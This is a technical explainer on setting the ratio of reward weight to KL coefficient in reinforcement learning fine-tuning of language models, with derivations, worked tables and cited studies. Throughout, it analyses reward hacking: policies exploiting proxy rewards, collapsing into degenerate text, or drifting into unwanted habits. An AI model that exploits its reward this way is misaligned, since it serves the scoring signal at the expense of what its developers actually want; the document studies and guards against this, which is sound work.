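# Balancing reward strength against the KL penalty in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

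## The reward, the penalty and the two ways training goes wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first set these probabilities by training the model to predict large amounts of existing text and then, usually, to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which comes next, the model generates its own responses, some process scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

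The scores are imperfect, so training hard on them can produce responses that score well but read badly. Many developers therefore add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. They measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Much of the skill is in choosing how strong to make the reward relative to the penalty.

### Once round the training loop

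Reinforcement learning has its own word, *policy*, for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model in training and the actions are its responses. Next to it the developers keep a frozen copy, the *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a collection.
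2. The policy generates a response, or several, by sampling from its own probabilities.
3. A scorer turns the response into a number, the reward.
4. The program looks up how probable the response is under the policy and under the reference policy, and charges a penalty based on the difference.
5. An optimiser adjusts the policy's weights, so that responses that did better than expected become more probable and the others less so.

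The loop repeats many times. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought this recipe to large pretrained language models and used two million prompt–response pairs per run.

Two algorithms are commonly used for the fifth step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability just before the update. It clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow interval around 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but drops the extra network that PPO trains to predict expected reward. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and compares each response's score with the group's average. Clipping limits the size of a single update,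 but many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy, and the KL penalty measures that distance.

The number in the third step can come from several places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then fitted a model whose score difference predicts the choice:

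$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

People should prefer response A half the time when its score equals B's, and about 88% of the time when its score is 2 points higher. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

For mathematics or programming, a simple check can replace the reward model, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its tests. Practitioners call rewards from such checks *verifiable rewards*. In *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on training methods, Lambert describes the result as the same loop with a different source of reward.

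Either way, the score is a *proxy reward* for the *true reward*, the quality that the developers care about, and the two can differ in ordinary ways. Stiennon's team asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained on that reward model is rewarded at least slightly for length, whether or not length improves the summary.

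### What training maximises

With both terms in place, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = w\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy, r the reward, and 𝔼 an average over prompts and responses. The *reward weight* w multiplies the reward before it enters the objective. The *KL coefficient* β sets how much weighted reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence. Published versions often fix one of the two numbers. For example, Ziegler's team left the reward unweighted and varied β.

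For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For each response the policy produces, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the policy produces, measured in *nats*. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

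Suppose that a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. Training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. Moving all the way to A costs ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Now let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with w = 1. The objective then takes these values:

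| Probability of A | KL divergence | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 | −2.78 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −5.93 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty hardly matters, and the policy that always answers A scores highest of the three. At β = 1 the 90% policy scores slightly higher than the other two. At β = 10 the penalty for either change far exceeds the reward gained, so the unchanged policy scores highest.

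The KL divergence depends heavily on how likely the reference policy was to give A. If that probability had been 1%, moving all the way to A would produce a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. More generally, if training keeps only a set of the reference policy's responses and leaves their relative odds unchanged, a divergence of one nat corresponds to keeping 37% of responses. Ziegler's team allowed ten nats for one of their tasks, where continuations were about two dozen tokens long. That is a lot of selection for such short text, since the reference policy would produce a response in that set only about once in 22,000 attempts.

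The KL divergence is only loosely a distance, because it depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the 90/10 example changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51. The order in the formula above most heavily penalizes responses that are common under the policy but rare under the reference policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this direction the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression the forward KL, so the formula identifies the direction more reliably than the name does.

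### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory, and applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy, then used reinforcement learning to teach rules of composition such as staying in key. To balance the reward against the KL term, they divided the reward by a constant c and left the KL term at full strength, which in the notation above means β = 1 and w = 1/c.

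The researchers' reasons for keeping the network close to the original still apply. Hand-written rewards are incomplete, the original network has learned things about music that no rule expresses, and a generator should produce varied output. The original network put 63% of its notes in excessively repeated runs, and reinforcement learning reduced that to nearly zero. A comparison network trained on the rules alone, with no term keeping it close to the original, chose notes that the original rated about as probable as random picks from the 38 options. Raising c kept the melodies closer to the songs, but the researchers settled on c = 0.5 because they liked the sound best. In the molecule experiment, they also saw the network exploit its reward by repeatedly generating the trivial molecule "N" or long chains of carbon atoms, and they responded by changing the reward.

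Ziegler's team carried the penalty over to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for three reasons. First, it was meant to act as an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability more widely over different responses. Second, it was meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful, since people had compared only text from the original model or text fairly similar to it. Third, for tasks such as continuing a story cheerfully, the penalty was part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant to the prompt.

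One formula can do several jobs because the charge on a single response splits in two:

$$-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;=\; \beta\,\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,\ln \pi(y\mid x)$$

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the first part favours text that is likely under the reference policy, which mostly means fluent text. The second part favours text that is unlikely under the policy itself, which discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one answer. In the two-response example, a policy that produces A 90% of the time receives a penalty of 0.59β whenever it produces A and a bonus of 1.61β whenever it produces B.

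Both parts seem to be needed. When Ziegler's team removed the penalty and trained on a classifier that scores positive sentiment, the policy produced the same gibberish ("These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!") for each of the prompts they printed, and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. When they added an entropy bonus, still with no pull towards the reference policy, the text varied slightly more but was still gibberish.

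### Drift and collapse

That failed run combined two faults that can also occur separately. *Drift* is movement away from the reference policy that brings no real improvement. The policy can exploit errors in the reward, lose skills, or produce worse language. *Collapse* is a loss of variety in the responses or a breakdown into degenerate output.

A mild case of drift reached the public in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in its responses rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate without that setting. The habit was unintended, though the responses could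 otherwise be good. OpenAI does not discuss a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether a tighter one would have prevented the drift.

Collapse can happen while the answers are still correct. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries. In one run without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, after which accuracy stopped improving. A policy that keeps sampling nearly the same query has few alternatives left to learn from. This was one run of one small model, but the mechanism is general. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes collapse as a consequence of naively applying the plain reward objective. If answer A scores 1.00 and answer B scores 0.99, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives A, even though B is almost as good.

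Entropy doesn't measure quality, though, since a policy can lose variety because it has found the right answer, and a high-entropy policy may produce a variety of wrong ones.

Developers would like a KL coefficient low enough for the policy to learn useful new behaviour but high enough to keep it from learning disastrous exploits. A rough calculation shows how this can be possible. Suppose that the reference policy produces a useful behaviour once in 100 responses and a disastrous exploit once in a million, and that both raise the reward by the same amount. Making the useful behaviour routine adds about 4.6 nats of KL divergence, while making the exploit routine adds about 13.8. The coefficient can then be set so that the extra reward exceeds the penalty for the useful behaviour but not for the exploit. If the exploit raises the reward three times as much, however, no coefficient does both.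 Whether a workable range exists therefore depends on how the rewards compare as well as on how rare the exploit was to begin with.

The KL penalty discourages text that is unlikely under the reference policy, but that isn't always the text people want to avoid. Ziegler's team once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while the KL penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. Because the labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* argues more generally that a KL constraint may fail to control a sufficiently advanced learner if the reference policy is a predictive model of a trusted agent.

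## How the ratio of reward to penalty fixes the target policy

For any reward and any KL coefficient above zero, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and a short formula gives it. A real training run only approaches this target policy, but the formula shows which policy a given reward weight and KL coefficient move the run towards, and how much exploitation of the reward to expect if it got there.

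### The optimum

Take a single prompt. The target policy starts from each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

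Ziegler and colleagues used this formula without deriving it. A short proof comes from Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. First write the objective as one average over responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,w\,r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since w·r equals β times the logarithm of exp(w·r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

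$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(w\,r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is Z times π*, so

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Any other policy falls short of that maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the target π*, a shortfall that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls regret. The penalty uses a different KL divergence, measured from the reference policy.

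The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds, because Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(r_A-r_B)}{\beta}\right)$$

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, each additional β by which A's weighted reward exceeds B's multiplies the odds of A against B by e, about 2.7. If their rewards are equal, the odds are the same as under the reference policy. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Adding the same number to every reward on a prompt does not change the target policy.

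Papers differ in whether β multiplies or divides the reward. The formula here divides by β, but *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) multiplies by it, so a large β in that paper means a weak KL penalty relative to the reward.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt allows three kinds of answer. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better answer 9.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Their true rewards, which reflect the developers' preferences, are 0, 1 and −5, so the exploit has the highest proxy reward even though it is the worst answer. The reward weight is 1.

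At β = 1.2 the exponential factors are 1, 2.30 and 12.2. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.9, 0.228 and 0.012, which add up to 1.14. Dividing by that sum gives the third row of the table. The other rows follow in the same way.

| β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | KL from reference (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.094 |
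| 2 | 84.3% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.132 |
| 1.2 | 78.9% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 0.062 | 0.23 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.20 | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 6.55 | 2.92 | −4.8 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, but the true reward peaks near β = 1.2 and then falls. Below about β = 0.78, the target policy is worse than no training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works through a similar toy problem and calls the point where true reward starts to fall a hacking threshold.

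As w/β rises, the mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the current target policy, so it peaks where that covariance falls to zero. At the reference policy, the covariance is positive because exploits are so rare that a high proxy score nearly always means a better answer. Near β = 1.2, exploits have become common enough to cancel the covariance, even though the reward function is the same. A proxy that looks reliable on samples from the reference policy can therefore still push training toward worse answers.

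As β approaches zero, the exploit's share approaches 100% without reaching it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of training on noisy automatic checks. In that model, any positive KL coefficient holds the share of bad answers at a stable level below 100%, but that level gets arbitrarily close to 100% as the coefficient shrinks.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a rarely compared answer can get an even larger reward error than a score of 3 for a harmful answer. In its three-answer problem, one answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Labellers compare the good answer with the first bad one 1,000 times and with the second only once. Human choices are noisy, so the single comparison goes the wrong way with probability 0.27. When it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly rates the second bad answer infinitely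 far above the good one, and no KL coefficient can outweigh an infinite reward. Real reward models give finite scores, but the example shows why their largest errors may be on answers that labellers rarely saw.

If the exploit had really been worth 3, the proxy and true columns would agree and a lower β would always be better. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are closer to this case. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained small language models against a sharpened version of the starting model. Lower coefficients gave higher and steadier accuracy on a test of 500 problems.

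### Only the ratio counts

The reward weight w and the KL coefficient β affect the target policy only through their ratio, w/β. Doubling w therefore gives the same target as halving β. Doubling both doubles the objective's value for every policy but leaves the target unchanged.

A coefficient therefore means little until one knows the scale of the reward. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, if one response scores 1 point above another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 22,000. If the two differ by only 0.1 points because the reward model uses a different scale, the factor is 2.7. Raising w is not equivalent to lowering β in recipes that normalise the reward before weighing it against the penalty, since the normalisation undoes any change in w.

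Developers can change the ratio even after training. The logarithm of a target probability is the reference log-probability plus w·r/β plus a constant, so a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities gives the target for a different coefficient. For example, averaging the log-probabilities of the reference policy and the example's β = 1.2 policy equally gives the β = 2.4 policy exactly. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) does this for each token during generation. With weight λ on the trained model, the effective coefficient becomes β/λ. This is only approximate for text of many tokens, because the constants differ between contexts. The method also doubles the time and memory needed for generation, but it lets developers try several strengths without retraining.

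### The price of a nat

Some developers fix a KL budget instead of a coefficient and look for the highest reward within it. The best policy has the same form in both cases. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the best policy under a budget is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward, with the strength of the reweighting chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.062 nats corresponds to β = 1.2.

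Only one coefficient can fit a given budget, because the divergence rises steadily as β falls. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the rate for distributions of this kind. Writing t for w/β,

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dt}=t\,\mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{dt}=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

where the variance is that of the reward under the target policy. Dividing the second by the first and multiplying by w gives

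$$\frac{d\,(w\,\mathbb{E}[r])}{d\,\mathrm{KL}}=\beta$$

β is the rate at which the weighted reward rises with the KL budget at the current point. At β = 1.2, increasing the budget by 0.01 nats raises the mean proxy reward by about 0.012. When the budget is too large to constrain the policy, the rate is zero. In the example, this happens above 6.9 nats, the KL divergence of a policy that gives the exploit every time.

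Lowering the coefficient β raises the proxy reward, but by less for each added nat of KL divergence. Going from the reference policy to β = 2 raises the proxy reward by 0.063 for 0.017 nats, or about 3.7 per nat. The gain is 0.62 per nat from β = 1 to β = 0.5, and 0.37 per nat from β = 0.5 to β = 0.25. That last step adds more than five nats and raises the proxy reward by almost 2, but lowers the true reward by more than 4.

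No policy earns more proxy reward than the target policy at the same KL divergence, so varying β across all its values traces the best possible trade-off between the two. Yang and colleagues show that a policy that stays within the KL budget and earns ε less reward than the optimum is within wε/β nats of it. At β = 1.2, a policy that earns 0.01 less reward is within about 0.008 nats of the target. Two training methods that both come close to the best reward for a given budget must therefore produce nearly the same answers, including those that exploit the proxy reward.

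### When a workable band exists

The example also shows when a *workable band* exists, which is a range of coefficients at which the better answer becomes common while the exploit stays rare. The name and the thresholds below are illustrative, as the field has no standard definition.

Counting against ordinary answers keeps the algebra short. Say that the developers will tolerate at most one exploit for every 50 ordinary answers. The reference policy gives one for every 900, so the odds may grow by a factor of 18 at most:

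$$e^{3/\beta}<18 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \beta>\frac{3}{\ln 18}\approx 1.04$$

Say too that they want at least one better answer for every five ordinary ones. The reference policy gives 0.11 for each ordinary answer, so the odds must grow by a factor of at least 1.82:

$$e^{1/\beta}\ge 1.82 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \beta\le\frac{1}{\ln 1.82}\approx 1.67$$

Any coefficient between 1.04 and 1.67 meets both demands, and the peak of the true reward, near 1.2, lies inside the band.

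If the exploit scores 6 instead of 3, the lower limit doubles to 2.08 while the upper limit stays at 1.67, so no coefficient works. Changing the reward weight can't help because it scales both limits by the same factor. With these thresholds, a workable coefficient exists only if the exploit's reward advantage is less than about 4.8 times that of the better answer.

A smaller β is enough to keep an exploit rare if the reference policy produces it less often, but the minimum β depends on that frequency only through a logarithm. If the reference policy gave the exploit once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, the odds could grow by a factor of 18,000, and even an exploit that scores 6 would stay rare at any β above 0.61. The thousandfold drop in frequency lowers the minimum β by a factor of about 3.4.

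The limits also depend on how the shares are calculated. If the exploit must stay under 2% of all answers and the better answer must reach 20% of all answers, the original band narrows to roughly 0.94–1.20.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential factor is the evidence, and the target policy is the posterior. In the example at β = 1.2, the prior odds of an exploit against an ordinary answer are 1 to 900, and the evidence multiplies them by 12.2, to about 1 to 74. Strictly, the evidence should be a probability, so no reward may exceed zero. Subtracting 3 from every reward meets this requirement and leaves the target unchanged.

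For a reward model trained on human comparisons, a 2-point lead predicts an 88% preference, or odds of e², about 7.4 to 1. With β = w, the target policy multiplies the reference odds by those preference odds. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e²⁰, nearly 500 million, as if ten independent panels had all reported the same preference. Setting β well below w therefore treats one noisy score as far stronger evidence than the human data supplied.

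In the Bayesian view, fine-tuning can also fail either because developers defined a bad target or because training approximated a good one poorly. The true reward of −0.63 at β = 0.5 is due to a bad target, so a better optimiser would only reach that target sooner.

The same work also argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Its reasoning is that maximising reward without the KL term degrades the text, while methods that match a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, so the benefit must come from the matching. This is a fair argument about why the penalty helps, but it is less useful for choosing the penalty's strength, and the work acknowledges that the Bayesian perspective offers limited guidance on such settings.

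It also lists an unexplained regularity: in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The optimum does reproduce this in one simple case. If scores under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain in mean reward along the family of optimal policies is exactly

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

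For other distributions, the relation holds approximately near the reference policy. It may not explain the measured curves, because a policy still in training need not belong to the family of optimal policies.

### How DPO inherits the coefficient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, yet it keeps β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the reward, with w = 1:

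$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and one can compute that reward from the policy. In the example, the β = 1.2 policy raises the probability of the better answer from 9.9% to 20.0% and lowers that of the ordinary answer from 90% to 78.9%. The logarithms of these two new-to-old probability ratios differ by 0.833, and multiplying by 1.2 recovers the reward difference of 1.

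The Z term is hard to compute for real text, but human comparisons depend only on differences in reward, where it cancels. Putting the difference into the preference formula gives a loss that contains only the two policies, the preferred response y₊ and the rejected response y₋:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

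Here σ(z) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The coefficient β now determines how far the policy must move to match a given preference. If people favour one response 88% of the time, the loss is lowest when the log-odds between the two responses shift by 2/β, which is 2 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1.

This works only if the data show how strong the preference is. Often a dataset contains each pair only once, with one winner, so the loss keeps falling as the winner's odds grow, without limit and at any β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this as DPO overfitting the preferences and ignoring the KL term. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) aims to prevent this by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one that is lowest when the log-odds have shifted by exactly 1/β, so a larger shift raises the loss again (*From RLHF to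 Direct Alignment*, 2026). *Preference as Reward* argues that neither DPO nor IPO restrains the policy properly, because the responses in a preference dataset do not cover everything the reference policy can produce.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

KL divergences are hard to picture, and a simpler procedure gives them a scale. In *best-of-n sampling* the reference policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Nobody retrains anything, but the procedure defines a new policy, whose divergence from the reference policy is approximately

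$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, and for n = 64 it gives 3.2 nats. The ten nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for their sentiment task correspond to picking the best of about 60,000 continuations.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, the real divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats, which is a reasonable assumption for long text but not for short answers.

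Yang and colleagues show that best-of-n becomes equivalent to the optimal policy for long responses if the tokens are independent and their rewards add up. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend this result to tokens that depend on the preceding ones. For a single token, they find that the two policies coincide exactly only if the rewards follow one particular exponential distribution.

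In the three-answer example they differ a great deal. Best-of-16 returns the ordinary answer 18.5% of the time, the better answer 79.9% and the exploit 1.6%. The actual divergence is 1.42 nats, well under the formula's 1.8, because repeats are common among three answers. The optimal policy with the same divergence has β ≈ 0.48:

| Policy at 1.42 nats | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
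|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Optimum, β ≈ 0.48 | 23.4% | 1.06 | −0.81 |

The optimum necessarily earns more proxy reward than best-of-n, but it does far worse on the true reward because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. Best-of-n selects an exploit that scores 6 no more often than one that scores 3, and either exploit must first appear among the samples. Two policies equally far from the reference can therefore differ greatly in how much they exploit the proxy reward. The advantage of best-of-n shrinks as n grows, and with n = 1,000 it returns the exploit 63% of the time.

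### How close training comes

Ziegler and colleagues compared their runs with the optimum on a task with a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. To estimate the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, they sampled many continuations from a 124-million-parameter reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β) for a range of coefficients β. After training on the usual two million continuations, PPO still showed what they call a significant gap from optimality, but more training largely closed it.

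Their reweighting method works only at modest divergences, because each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. PPO kept finding higher rewards at divergences where the estimate needed more samples than the team could draw. When they can draw enough samples, researchers still use reweighting as a stand-in for training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for instance, treats it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

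Rafailov and colleagues also found a shortfall, using a different method. They trained models to write positive film reviews in 22 runs, with KL targets of 3 to 12 nats for PPO and coefficients from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No policy can beat the optimum at a given divergence, so PPO must have been below it. The comparison covers one task and was run by DPO's inventors, but it agrees with the earlier result.

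The coefficient therefore fixes the target policy, but a run may stop well before reaching it. Ziegler's team saw runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds end at quite different KL divergences. Stopping early also restrains the policy. In the example, a run at β = 0.5 could look healthy until the policy found the exploit, then deteriorate with more training at the same setting.

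## Scaling, bounding and combining reward signals

The effect of the coefficients in the three-answer example depends on its rewards being 0, 1 and 3. In a real run, the size of the rewards depends on how developers trained the scorer and processed its output. Those choices can change the effective w/β, or cancel w altogether, even when nobody edits w or β.

### The unit of a reward-model score

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change the target policy, but rescaling them does. In theory, a one-point lead always means that the higher-scoring response is preferred by odds of 2.7 to 1. In practice, a reward model can be overconfident, and two models that rank responses in the same order can spread their scores very differently. If developers switch to a model whose scores are twice as far apart and keep the KL coefficient β the same, they double the strength of the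 reward relative to the KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues faced this problem within single runs. When they collected labels during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting its final layer from random values. To keep the scale consistent, they normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy. Dividing by the standard deviation s is the same as setting w to 1/s, so β becomes the number of standard deviations of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. If scores follow a bell curve, β ≈ 0.22 then puts the target policy 10 nats from the reference policy, whatever the reward model's original units.

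In the three-answer example, the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.31. Normalising multiplies every reward difference by 3.2, so β must rise from 1.2 to about 3.8 to keep the same target. Normalisation makes a coefficient easier to reuse with another reward model, but it cannot create a workable band, and neither can any other change of reward weight.

### Dividing by each group's spread

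GRPO also normalises, but separately for each prompt and at every step. For a group of responses with mean reward μ and standard deviation s, the *advantage* of response i, which sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages it, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

With four responses per group, this gives:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
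| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.005 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When training normalises rewards by dividing them by their spread, multiplying the rewards by 10 changes nothing, because their spread also grows tenfold. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the division doesn't affect it, so the reward weight has no effect and β alone sets the balance. Some developers subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues that this order distorts the objective.

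When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a score difference of 0.01, which may be noise, produces the same advantage as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage and attributes reward exploitation in image generation to it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses in a group, the division preserves only the sign of the difference. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) says many implementations still divide by default.

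The division effectively sets w to 1/s for each prompt. For right-or-wrong rewards in a large group, s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct responses. The weight is therefore 2 when the policy solves a problem half the time, 3.3 when it solves it 10% of the time, and 10 at 1%. The weight changes as training changes the success rate, so w/β changes during a run even when β is fixed.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates how this affects the target policy when β is large. With raw rewards, the KL divergence between the starting policy and the target is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the success rate, so it is five times smaller at a 5% success rate than at 50%. With standardised rewards, it is about 1/(2β²) for every prompt, so the policy can move as far on hard problems as on moderate ones.

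Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division by the standard deviation, so the reward weight matters again, but a β tuned with the division in place may be too strong. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a driving planner, explains that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the push from the reward. Without it, the KL term can dominate and suppress improvement. *Plan-R1* divides by a fixed constant instead, partly for safety, because unsafe situations produced more varied rewards and dividing by the standard deviation gave them less weight. To vary the strength by prompt, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests adjusting β for each prompt, because group normalisation cancels any per-prompt scaling of right-or-wrong rewards.

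When all the responses in a group score the same, the reward contributes no gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates, from known solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. If the KL penalty is in the loss, it still pulls the policy towards the reference policy on those groups, with no reward gradient from them to oppose it.

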